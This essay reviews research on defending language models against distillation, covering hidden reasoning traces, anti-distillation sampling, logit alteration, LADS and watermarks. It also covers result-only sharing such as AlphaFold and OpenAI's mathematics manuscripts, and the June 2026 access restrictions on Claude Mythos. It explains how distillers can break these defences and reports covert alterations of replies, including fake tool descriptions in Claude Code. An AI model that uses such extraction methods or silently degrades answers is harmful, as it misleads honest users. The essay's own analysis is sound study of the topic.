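In September 2024 OpenAI released the first version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Customers saw the final answer and a model-written summary of the reasoning, but not the reasoning itself. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding it. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, whose reasoning traces anyone can read, but the other big American suppliers followed OpenAI. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT, Claude and Gemini models now all return summaries in place of full traces.

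Reasoning traces make good training data because they contain the steps that lead to an answer. A supplier that hides them hopes to sell the benefit of a reasoning model while giving away less of its capability. Other proposals leave the traces visible but alter them so that a person can still use them while a model trained on them learns little.

### What a student loses without the trace

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) measured what happens when a student model trains on a teacher's bare answers. The teacher, a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, responded to 3,000 mathematics problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 general requests. A Qwen student with 7 billion weights scored 67.8% on MATH-500 when trained on the full responses. When trained on only the final answers, it scored 31.4%, which was worse than before any training, apparently because it had learned to skip the working. A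 developer who noticed this would discard the bare answers, so they leak no capability in mathematics.

The results for programming were quite different. The student scored 91.5% on a coding test after training on full responses and 93.9% after training on code without comments. Jiang attributes this to the fact that a program already contains the reasoning, since it spells out every step of the solution. A supplier can't deliver the program without revealing those steps.

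The fall in mathematics is probably exaggerated. Stripping the working also cut the teacher's own score from 78.4% to 12.6%, which Jiang attributes to the loss of the reasoning. But deleting text from a finished response cannot change its final answer, so the procedure presumably lost or garbled many answers. If so, the student trained on faulty answers as well as without the working. A supplier that hides the trace properly would leave the answers intact. Still, the arithmetic results in *The Distillation Game* also suggest a fall.

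Suppliers return summaries of the reasoning, and the evidence on these is less reassuring for them. Most experiments test a student model straight after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues point out that a serious developer would continue with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did when it built R1. They found that after this further training, students trained on material derived from summaries had improved about as much as students trained on full traces. They tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, and told the three companies, which agreed to publication.

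Their explanation is that distillation widened the range of problems a student could solve given many attempts, while reinforcement learning made the student more likely to succeed at the first attempt. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and a student may be able to produce a few without a perfect copy of the teacher's reasoning.

There are reasons for caution. For lack of computing power, Javaheri and colleagues could combine the two kinds of training only in models with at most 3 billion weights, and the tests were all in mathematics. They also found that reinforcement learning alone usually beat distillation alone, whereas DeepSeek found the reverse with a 32-billion-weight student. (DeepSeek's students had R1 as their teacher, a far stronger model than the 14-billion-weight one that Javaheri and colleagues mostly used.)

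If the result holds for larger models, it weakens Anthropic's claim to have cut what distillers obtain by 90 to 99%. At least part of that estimate counts reasoning tokens, and a distiller who lost the reasoning traces but kept the summaries might have lost much less than estimated.

### Text that reads well and teaches badly

Anti-distillation methods change a model's outputs to make them poor training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known one, which relies on a small proxy model to stand in for the unknown student.

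The supplier first works out which small change to the proxy's weights would most increase its errors on, say, a mathematics test, and makes a copy of the proxy with that change. Each time the teacher is about to write a token, the system compares the two versions:

Δ(token) = [ln p_worse(token) − ln p_proxy(token)] / ε

Here p_proxy is the original proxy's probability for the token, p_worse is the damaged copy's, and ε sets the size of the change. If Δ is positive, training the proxy on that token would push its weights towards the damaged version. The teacher then picks its token with a probability proportional to

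exp( ln p_teacher(token) / T + λ × Δ(token) )

where T is the temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose T is 1, λ is 0.5, and the teacher gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two tokens whose Δ values are −0.5 and 1. The new probabilities are about 0.41 and 0.59, so the teacher now prefers the token it liked less. Over a long trace these nudges add up.

Savani and colleagues tuned the defence against a Qwen proxy and tested it on a Llama student. The teacher was a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The student scored lower after distillation than before, while the teacher still solved 70% of school arithmetic problems. When the teacher's temperature was instead raised until its traces were equally useless to the student, the teacher solved only 20%.

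But 70% is a poor result for that teacher. Without any defence, it scored 88.8% on a corrected version of the same test in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026). At 70%, customers would get nearly three times as many wrong answers. Javaheri and colleagues doubt that a supplier would accept even a 10% relative loss.

Ma and colleagues avoid this loss by letting the teacher finish and then having a second model rewrite the trace. The rewriter must keep the final answer correct and the text coherent. They had a language model propose instructions for the rewriter, trained proxy students on the traces each instruction produced, and fed the results back for another round. The best instruction cut student accuracy by up to 61.3%, with larger drops for more capable students, and left students below 20% on both school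 arithmetic and the harder MATH problems.

The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on arithmetic and 22% on MATH. The rewriter, gpt-oss-120b, was much larger than the 7-billion-weight teacher and corrected the teacher's mistakes while rewriting its traces. A supplier protecting its best model has no better model to do the rewriting, and it would also have to pay for writing every trace twice.

Later work tries to make the alterations less obvious. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only a few influential parts of a trace and takes into account how easily a distiller could notice the changes. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that checking the teacher's accuracy is not enough, because customers also need readable traces.

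### Altered probabilities and shared random numbers

A supplier that returns logits has more to protect than text. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models*, describe the extra information as conditional mutual information:

I(X; Z | Y) = H(X | Y) − H(X | Z, Y)

X is the text so far, Y is the correct next token, Z is the logits, and H measures uncertainty. The formula gives how much the logits reduce uncertainty about the text when the correct token is already known. If this were zero, the logits would be no more useful to a student than the correct token alone.

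Fang and colleagues multiply the teacher's logits by a table of numbers trained to do two things. It must keep the correct token likely, and it must make the altered logits push a stand-in student's weights in a different direction than the original logits would. The teacher's score on MATH-500 fell only from 53.8% to 50.4%. Fang and colleagues also report how well students do when trained on correct answers without a teacher, which is close to the "best other route" in the definition of a leak.

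| Qwen student and test | No teacher | Original logits | Altered logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, school arithmetic | 68.4 | 73.1 | 71.7 |
| 1.5 billion, school arithmetic | 58.8 | 62.9 | 58.5 |
| 0.5 billion, school arithmetic | 36.5 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| 3 billion, MATH-500 | 49.4 | 50.8 | 44.0 |
| 1.5 billion, MATH-500 | 31.8 | 33.2 | 29.4 |
| 0.5 billion, MATH-500 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 18.4 |

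In five of the six rows, the altered logits are worse than no teacher, so the developer would ignore them and the leak would be zero. In the first row, the leak shrinks from 4.7 points to 3.3. But these leaks were already small, few commercial APIs still return logits, and the method does not stop a developer from training on the text.

The theory behind the method is also weaker than it looks. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying the logits by a table can't increase the conditional mutual information. But if the table has an inverse, as tables of this form nearly always do, the multiplication leaves that information unchanged. The altered logits still contain it, and the students did worse because ordinary training could no longer use it well.

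Lossless anti-distillation sampling (LADS), introduced in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026), preserves the quality of each answer. A language model uses random numbers to choose its tokens, and normally every request gets fresh ones. LADS instead ties the random numbers to the topic of the request and to how many requests on that topic the account has already made. A customer with one account sees nothing unusual. But two accounts that ask similar questions at the same point in their histories get the same random numbers, so they tend to get similar answers. A distiller with thousands of accounts, like those Anthropic describes, would collect many near-duplicates.

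In the simplest version, if K accounts make T requests each, the gap between a student's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, instead of 1/√(K × T) without the defence. With 50 accounts, the defence makes the gap about seven times as large. When requests cover N topics, the rate becomes 1/√(N × T), so the defence works best against many accounts that ask about a few topics.

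The measured effect is moderate. With a 397-billion-weight Qwen teacher, an 8-billion-weight Llama student's score on school arithmetic rose from 43.6% to 73.4% after ordinary distillation, and to 62.7% under LADS. Across five pairings of student and test, LADS removed between 19% and 44% of the gain. The experiment suited LADS because the teacher answered every question in ten different wordings, so the answers overlapped heavily. In a separate test on images, sharing the random numbers did the student little harm until the sharing was nearly complete, when the harm became large.

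### What a defence has to withstand

All of these results depend on what the distiller can do. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) object that most experiments assume the distiller asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. They want every claim about a defence to state how many requests the distiller can make, how many different questions it has, and which API features it can use.

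To show why this matters, they repeated the antidistillation sampling experiment with the same models and 5,231 arithmetic questions. They focused on settings where the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. A slightly more careful distiller recovered much of the lost performance without making extra requests. One that could make more requests recovered nearly all of it at the milder settings. Changing one API feature, which some suppliers offer and others have withdrawn, almost cancelled the defence at all of these settings. The reported damage to students, around 40%, could drop to a few percent.

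Libon and colleagues also argue that a supplier using any defence that spoils some answers must allow repeat requests, because honest customers who get a bad answer will ask again. A distiller can then do the same. The more a supplier degrades its outputs, the more requests it must allow from everyone.

Javaheri and colleagues tested the same defence on a student with half a billion weights. After reinforcement learning, students trained on mildly or moderately spoiled traces did almost as well as one trained on clean traces, and better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but it also cut the teacher's accuracy by 86%. The researchers suspect that defences acting on a whole batch of answers could hold up better. LADS works across many answers at once, but its students had no reinforcement learning after distillation,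 so it hasn't been shown to survive that step.

Trace rewriting has done better so far. Ma and colleagues tested it against two more sophisticated distillers, and both produced worse students than the naive one did. The tests covered only students trained by imitation, however, and Ma and colleagues say other kinds of distillation need further work.

Jiang tested nine cruder measures: paraphrasing at three strengths, wrong answers in 5, 15 or 30% of replies, two limits on length, and the removal of working. Each student took three tests, for 27 results in all. Apart from the collapse in mathematics when working was removed, every score was at least 93% of what it was with no defence. With the strongest paraphrasing, the mathematics score was slightly higher than with no defence, at 69.4% against 67.8%.

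This seems to contradict Ma and colleagues, whose rewriting made student models much worse. The instructions probably explain the difference. Jiang's paraphraser had to preserve the meaning, while Ma and colleagues selected their instruction for how much it harmed students. Jiang also used a teacher and student from the same family, which may make distillation easier.

Giving wrong answers is the most discouraging case, because it harmed honest customers far more than the distiller. When 30% of replies were deliberately wrong, the teacher lost 23.5% of its mathematics score and the student lost under 2%.

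### Watermarks as evidence

A supplier that can't prevent copying may still want to prove that it happened. It can watermark its model's outputs with patterns that a student model picks up in training, then look for those patterns in the student. The minor isotopes in enriched uranium could similarly help investigators trace the material's source, but in both cases the recipient keeps what it has.

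Ma and colleagues hid an association between a chosen trigger and a chosen response in 10% of the teacher's traces. To check a suspect model, the supplier gives it the trigger and sees whether it produces the response. With 20 test questions, this method identified three students in 99 to 100% of trials. An older method based on substituting synonyms also detected all the copies, but it flagged models that were not copies in 99 to 100% of trials, so a detection rate is informative only alongside the false alarm rate.

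The new watermark's false alarm rate was 0% for two of the student models and 2% for the third, over 100 trials each. These are good laboratory results, but zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which is rather high for evidence in a trade dispute between governments.

A watermark also can't show how the outputs got into the training data. Diao and colleagues cite research in which a student model retained traces of a watermark even when only a small part of its training text was watermarked. DeepSeek says it found OpenAI's answers among ordinary web pages, and developers can also get outputs indirectly through the trade in saved conversations. A positive test would show that a model had trained on Claude's text, but its developer might never have opened an account with Anthropic.

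### Can a useful answer teach nothing?

An output can be useful to customers without being useful for distillation, although Jiang concludes otherwise. Cryptography provides a counterexample. A pseudorandom function combines an input with a secret key and returns a string that looks random to anyone without the key. If the function is secure, someone with realistic computing power who has seen a million inputs and outputs still can't predict the next output better than by guessing. Banks can use such functions to produce codes that confirm a payment is genuine, and collecting these codes doesn't help anyone make new ones.

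The claim holds only for a learner with limited computing power. A learner with unlimited power could try every key and identify the right one from a handful of examples. The examples contain the secret, but a learner with limited power would take too long to find it.

An answer can also be safe in this way without looking random. Imagine a service that splits very large numbers into their prime factors, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer. Its answers would be valuable and easy to check. But anyone can make similar examples by multiplying two large primes, so a student trained on the service's answers to such problems would learn nothing it couldn't have learned without the service, which means the capability leak is zero by definition.

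Most of what people want from a language model is unlike a list of codes. An explanation of one tax rule helps with similar cases, and a good bug fix shows how to fix related bugs. People find such answers useful because the answers connect with things they already understand, and a base model trained on human writing has absorbed many of the same connections. A developer who starts with that base model is therefore in a much better position than one who starts with a blank model and a list of codes. This is only a tendency, and it may not hold for some valuable tasks.

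Learning theory gives some idea of how many answers are too many. *OML* (2024), a proposal for distributing models while their owners keep control, first proves that no such scheme is perfectly secure against a recipient with unlimited computing power and unlimited answers. It then derives a cap on the number of answers N:

N < c × (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

where d measures the complexity of the model, ε is the error of the copy that the owner wants to prevent, δ is the probability of failure the owner will accept, and c is a constant. For a very complex model, an owner who minds only copies with an error of 1% can give out about 100 times as many answers as one who minds copies with an error of 10%.

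A supplier shouldn't set its limits by this formula, which assumes the student must learn the whole task from the answers. Muennighoff and colleagues got a large improvement from 1,000 examples because their base model already had most of the ability. The safe number of answers may therefore be far smaller than the teacher's complexity suggests.

Adding errors to the answers gives little protection either, at least in simple cases. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats any defence as a procedure that sometimes returns something other than the true answer. For models that sort inputs into two categories, it proves that the copier can overcome these errors with only a logarithmic factor more queries.

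Another approach is to monitor clients' queries without changing the model's answers. A defence of this kind should let honest clients use the model freely and catch those trying to copy it. Karchmer (2023), in *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, proves that no efficient defence can guarantee both for models simple enough to write as a decision tree of reasonable size. This is because queries meant for copying can look just like honest ones to any efficient observer.

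The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is very hard, which cryptographers generally believe. The solver has to recover a secret string of bits from statements about whether various groups of those bits add up to an odd or even number, and some of the statements are false.

The result covers decision trees and rules out a guarantee, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic's classifiers fail against real distillers, who may be careless. Suppliers can also use evidence other than the queries, such as payment details and the timing of accounts. Karchmer also shows that a defence that watches queries can be provably secure if the model is hard to learn from the queries the defence allows, but then much of the protection comes from the difficulty of the task, as it does with the bank's codes.

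### What honest customers lose

Hiding the trace makes the answer harder to check, though no less accurate. An engineer who gets a wrong result can't look through the model's working for the step that failed, and a summary may leave that step out. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks for a proof. The researcher needs the same steps that make the proof useful for training, so removing them would spoil it for both uses.

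LADS shifts the burden to a smaller group of users. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that academic teams testing a model through many accounts would see less varied answers than the model really gives, and they suggest separate access for such users.

The US agencies advise suppliers to alter replies to suspected distillers. This would spare most customers, since replies to trusted accounts stay the same, but its fairness depends on how well the supplier can tell distillers from honest customers. Suppose a company receives a billion requests a day and 3 million of them come from distillers, about as many as Alibaba's campaign sent at its peak. Suppose also that the company's filter catches 90% of the distillers' requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the upper limit Anthropic gives for its own filters. The company would then alter about 2.7 million replies to distillers and 1 million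 to honest customers, who would receive more than a quarter of the altered replies.

An honest customer whose request is blocked knows it and can complain or go elsewhere, but one who gets a subtly altered reply may rely on it without knowing. If the alteration only shortens an explanation, the harm is slight. A deliberate mistake in a program or a dosage could be serious, and the supplier would have introduced it knowing that some of its suspicions are wrong. Telling customers about altered replies would reduce the danger but also warn the distillers.

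Suppliers have already experimented with covert changes. Libon and colleagues report that leaked source code for Claude Code silently added descriptions of tools that did not exist to the model's instructions. This could contaminate a distiller's data, and an honest programmer would have had no reason to suspect it.

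## AlphaFold's structures and OpenAI's mathematics papers: sharing results instead of access

Suppliers that hide or alter a model's reasoning still let customers ask it whatever they like. A stricter supplier could run the model privately and give away only the finished results. Of all the ways to share the benefits of AI, this comes closest to selling reactor fuel, because the recipient never operates the machine that makes the product. Google DeepMind released the predicted shapes of more than 200 million proteins this way, and in October 2026 OpenAI released several hundred mathematics papers by a model it has not made available.

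### A database of protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, called its structure, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read a protein's sequence of amino acids cheaply, but finding its structure by experiment usually means growing a crystal of the protein and measuring how it scatters X-rays. Experimental structures therefore cover less than 0.1% of known sequences. These structures are free to download from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

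AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind announced in 2020, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. First, a search program finds related sequences from other organisms and aligns them. Positions that tend to change together during evolution are probably close together in the folded protein, so the alignment contains clues to the shape. AlphaFold 2 then returns coordinates for the atoms and scores its confidence in each part of the chain from 0 to 100.

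DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) publish AlphaFold's predictions in the AlphaFold Protein Structure Database. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024* (Varadi, Bertoni and colleagues, 2023) reported that it covered over 214 million sequences. Anyone can look up one protein or download the whole database, and the Creative Commons licence allows any use, including commercial, with credit. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 4.5 million website users.

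Protein structures and theorems stay useful after the supplier has gone. Taken literally, the definition of a capability leak would count this as a leak, although it is the benefit the supplier meant to give. For finished results, it is more sensible to measure whether they help the recipient produce new results without the supplier.

DeepMind also published AlphaFold 2's weights, so it shared access as well as results. Some researchers trained models on predicted structures from the database, while others ran AlphaFold 2 themselves to generate the structures they wanted. Either way, the student models learned from the predicted structures, not from AlphaFold 2's weights.

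### What other models learned from the structures

In *Learning inverse folding from millions of predicted structures* (2022), Hsu, Verkuil and colleagues trained models to do AlphaFold's task in reverse. The models take a protein's shape and generate a sequence that should fold into it, which is useful for designing new drugs and enzymes. The researchers had 16,153 experimental structures for training. They ran AlphaFold 2 on another 12 million sequences and trained three models with and without the predicted structures. The scores below are the percentage of positions where a model's amino acid matched the natural protein's.

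| Model | Experimental structures only | With 12 million predictions added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million weights | 42.2 | 38.6 |
| 21 million weights | 39.2 | 50.8 |
| 142 million weights (ESM-IF1) | 38.3 | 51.6 |

ESM-IF1 gained 13.3 points from the predictions, but the leak is 9.4 points, because a developer without them would have used the smallest model, which scored 42.2. This comparison ignores the cost of making 12 million predictions, but spending that money on a larger model would apparently have achieved little, since the larger models did worse when trained on experimental data alone.

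It is less clear how much of this gain came from AlphaFold's ability. In ordinary distillation, the student model learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Here AlphaFold's predicted structures were the inputs, and the student learned to output the real proteins' sequences. Hsu and colleagues compare this to a machine translation technique that works even when the machine-generated half of each training example is poor. A weaker predictor might therefore have done nearly as well, and an academic one, RoseTTAFold, already existed. In their conference slides, they add that training on predicted structures alone doesn't work.

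Later researchers needed far fewer structures. *Reinforcement learning on structure-conditioned categorical diffusion for protein inverse folding* (2024) reports results close to ESM-IF1's, and better on one test, using 100,000 structures from the public database. *SimpleFold* (2025), by contrast, describes a model for AlphaFold's own task that trained on experimental structures and up to 8.6 million predicted ones from the AlphaFold database and a similar public collection.

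AlphaFold's confidence scores are meant to help biologists judge which parts of a prediction to trust, but they also make it easier for developers to filter out bad training data. SimpleFold's developers kept only structures with an average score above 80, and Hsu and colleagues masked the parts that scored below 90.

### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2

Academic researchers also trained OpenFold, a copy of AlphaFold 2. *OpenProteinSet* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2023) describes its training data. On 90 test cases from a 2022 prediction contest, OpenFold averaged 73.8 out of 100 and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6, a difference well within the margin of error.

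OpenFold's developers, Ahdritz and colleagues, followed DeepMind's published training procedure, which uses the model's own predictions. DeepMind first trained AlphaFold 2 on experimental structures, then had it predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences and trained on the confident predictions as well. A newcomer could do both rounds from scratch. To save computing power, the OpenFold team skipped the first round and used DeepMind's weights to predict about 270,000 structures. AlphaFold's outputs did leak capability by sparing the team a training run, but the team could have done that run itself with more computing power.

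OpenFold's test scores give one clue to how much the predictions helped the finished model. Versions trained briefly and only on experimental structures scored about 0.87 on a separate accuracy test with a maximum of 1. The final version, trained with the predictions and for over seven times as many steps, scored 0.907. The predictions can explain only part of that difference. Most of OpenFold's ability came from the published method and the public experimental data.

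At the time, the public database could not have replaced the 270,000 new predictions. Training AlphaFold 2 or one of its copies requires both a structure and an alignment for each protein, and the database contained only structures. Computing one sensitive alignment can take hours, and the full collection in OpenProteinSet took more than four million hours. But Bertoni and colleagues report that the database now supplies the alignments too. Biologists had good reasons to want them, but they are just as useful to anyone training an AlphaFold-like model on the database.

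### AlphaFold 3 and its copies

AlphaFold 3, launched in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. These predictions are worth much more to a drug company, and DeepMind shared the model much less freely. At first, outsiders could use it only through the AlphaFold Server website. According to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Server* guide, the service is for non-commercial use, accepts only small molecules on a fixed list, and allows each user 30 jobs a day. Users may not train similar structure-prediction models on its outputs.

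Under the daily limit, one account would need about 25 years to collect 270,000 structures, as many as OpenFold used. But the limit is only effective if checks on new accounts stop people from opening many of them. With 24,000 accounts, the number of fraudulent accounts Anthropic found in February 2026, someone could collect the same number of structures in less than a day.

DeepMind later began giving the weights to non-commercial researchers at its own discretion. Google DeepMind's request form, *AlphaFold 3*, repeats the ban on training similar models, and each copy of the weights contains an identifier that could help trace a leaked file. Researchers may share their predictions but must state that the terms still apply. The United States places similar conditions on the uranium it exports, but AlphaFold's terms are harder to enforce because it is hard to tell which structures a competitor's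 model trained on.

The ban also covers only models "similar to AlphaFold 3", so a model like ESM-IF1, which predicts a protein's sequence from its shape, may well fall outside it. Google DeepMind uses similar wording for its genetics model in the *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service*.

Nobody had to break these rules to build an alternative. Researchers at MIT released Boltz-1 in late 2024. Labmate Online reports that the work took four months. In *Boltz-1*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024) say the model matches AlphaFold 3's accuracy. They took the design from DeepMind's paper and its supplement and made some changes. Their experimental data came from the Protein Data Bank, with the same cut-off date as AlphaFold 3's.

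Boltz-1 did learn from AlphaFold outputs, but those outputs came from AlphaFold 2. For the first 53,000 of its 68,000 training steps, half the examples came from OpenFold's 270,000 predicted structures, so these made up about 39% of all the examples it saw. It is hard to tell how much they improved its accuracy, because training a full-sized model cost too much for the team to test even its own design changes one at a time.

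The ban on training with AlphaFold 3's outputs therefore did little to protect the model. DeepMind restricted the use of the outputs but published the model's design, as if Urenco had attached conditions to its enriched uranium and published its centrifuge drawings.

### Access to the best structure models in 2026

AlphaFold 3 is probably no longer the best model of its kind. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company with the same parent company as DeepMind, announced a system called IsoDDE. The company says IsoDDE is more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how small molecules bind to proteins. The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap* reports that the company uses IsoDDE every day to develop its own drugs. DeepMind gave away AlphaFold 2 almost without conditions and AlphaFold 3 with many, while Isomorphic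 keeps IsoDDE mainly for its own use.

Outsiders have alternatives to AlphaFold. *Boltz built its drug-discovery API 'for agents as much as for people'* (Buntz, 2026) lists Boltz, Chai, OpenFold and Protenix, and describes a new company that sells access to Boltz's latest models. Drug companies help pay for OpenFold because they don't want to depend on Google, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. The companies get early access in return, and the public gets the model, code and training data.

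New data keep arriving too. In May 2026, *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) described an open atlas, made with a model called ESMFold2, that vastly enlarges the stock of predicted structures. In August, a project called OpenBind released an open model and 717 new structures of proteins with small molecules bound to them, according to *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026). The second release is much smaller but may be more useful to a developer trying to catch up with Isomorphic, because it covers the kind of structure that IsoDDE is said to handle well.

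### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. OpenAI also released shortened accounts of the model's reasoning for ten of the families.

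Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a proof written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The count is 719 because OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day, after somebody found a sign error. It also revised 14 others. Outside mathematicians have not yet confirmed most of the results.

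The manuscripts' open-source licence allows rival developers to train on all of this. No developer appears to have reported doing so, but the manuscripts were published so recently that this is little evidence that none has. Even if no developer seeks them out, the manuscripts will probably end up in the training data of future base models, just as OpenAI's chatbot answers on public web pages ended up in DeepSeek's training data.

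The manuscripts would probably not help much. If they average 30,000 tokens each, which is a guess, they contain about 22 million tokens in total, or 0.5% of what DeepSeek used to train its student models. Muennighoff and colleagues succeeded with only 1,000 examples, but they chose questions that suited their student model. OpenAI's manuscripts deal with problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve, and a student model will not learn much from proofs it can't follow.

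A finished proof shows some reasoning, since it would be useless without its steps. But it leaves out the approaches that failed and whatever suggested the one that worked. A rival probably wants that part most, and OpenAI has published it only in abridged form, for 10 of 372 families.

A rival could also use the theorems stated in Lean as practice problems for reinforcement learning, since a program can check the solutions. If each family has one main result, there are about 156 such theorems, and most are probably too hard for the rival's model to learn from. The rival could turn the smaller steps of each proof into separate exercises, but Lean's free library already has far more practice material than OpenAI's release.

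Competitors also learn from the release what is possible and roughly what resources it takes. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. A rival would then have less reason to assume that it needs an elaborate system of many agents. But IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts or name the model. Rivals also cannot learn from a proof how to train a model that could write it.

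### Why the structures leak more than the proofs

Developers have trained useful models on 100,000 to 270,000 predicted structures, so a thousandth of the AlphaFold database would have been enough for them. A database that small would have been nearly useless to biologists, because each needs particular proteins, whereas a developer can use almost any varied sample. Publishing fewer results therefore hurts honest users long before it hinders anyone training a model.

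Coverage matters more. Every entry in the database is an example of the same task, and together the entries sample nearly the whole range of catalogued proteins. The mathematics papers are a few hundred examples scattered over number theory, geometry, algebra and mathematical physics. A model trained on them might learn a few techniques, but they leave most of mathematics uncovered.

It also matters who chooses the questions. The companies that distilled Claude could ask about whatever their own models did badly. Nobody outside OpenAI can direct its mathematics model to a chosen subject, and OpenAI can leave out any result it doesn't want to share. DeepMind left little out of its database, which was meant to cover every catalogued protein, so developers could select the entries they wanted, as SimpleFold's did.

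### What recipients can't ask

People who receive only finished results get answers to questions that someone else chose. The AlphaFold database suits this kind of sharing unusually well because biologists already had a list of protein sequences, and one predicted structure for each is useful to everybody. But it doesn't include a protein that a laboratory has just designed, or show how a company's secret drug candidate binds. Before its 2025 update, the database had also fallen several years behind the main catalogue of protein sequences, and users could fill the gap only by running a model themselves.

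Mathematicians outside OpenAI have even less say. Someone whose problem was not among the 4,000 gets nothing, and someone stuck on a step of a published proof can't ask the model to explain it. OpenAI's choice of problems can also disrupt other people's work. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao warning that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Tao worries that mathematicians will respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves.

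Companies can also give mathematicians access to a model instead of only its results. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) mentions six research papers that mathematicians wrote with help from Meta's Muse Spark, which they used through an ordinary chat window. The mathematicians solved five open problems, far fewer than OpenAI claims, but they were there to direct the work and understand it. OpenAI shares both results and access. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes free access to its best ChatGPT models for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians, while the model that produced the manuscripts stays in-house.

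A supplier can publish theorems, protein structures or fixes for software flaws (Anthropic's Claude Mythos has found many such flaws), because the same result helps everyone. But most uses of a language model, such as replying to letters sent to a tax office, need answers that nobody could prepare in advance.

A supplier could let people submit their own questions but limit the number, as AlphaFold Server does. Thirty jobs a day is plenty for a biologist who studies a few proteins, but an office that relies on a language model would use up thirty requests in a morning. Even that limit would allow some distillation, because a single account could collect 1,000 examples in just over a month.

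## Claude Mythos and the export order of June 2026: restricting who may use a model

A supplier can restrict who uses a model without restricting what it answers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 when it offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to organisations it had chosen. In June the US government restricted access to the next version by nationality.

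### Project Glasswing

A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can help either the bank or a thief, depending on who uses it first, so Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software got access. The price was $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million received, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage.

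On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, many in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before using the model. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a major attack on a typical partner's software could affect more than 100 million people.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable was for the general public and had classifiers that blocked potentially harmful cybersecurity requests, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

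Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and it faced criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

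Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted this result. On that reading, officials knew Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing the models, and they used export law because it was the tool they had.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. His second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of named organisations. Reddie's *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* (2026) notes that the exemption also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fable remained unavailable. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

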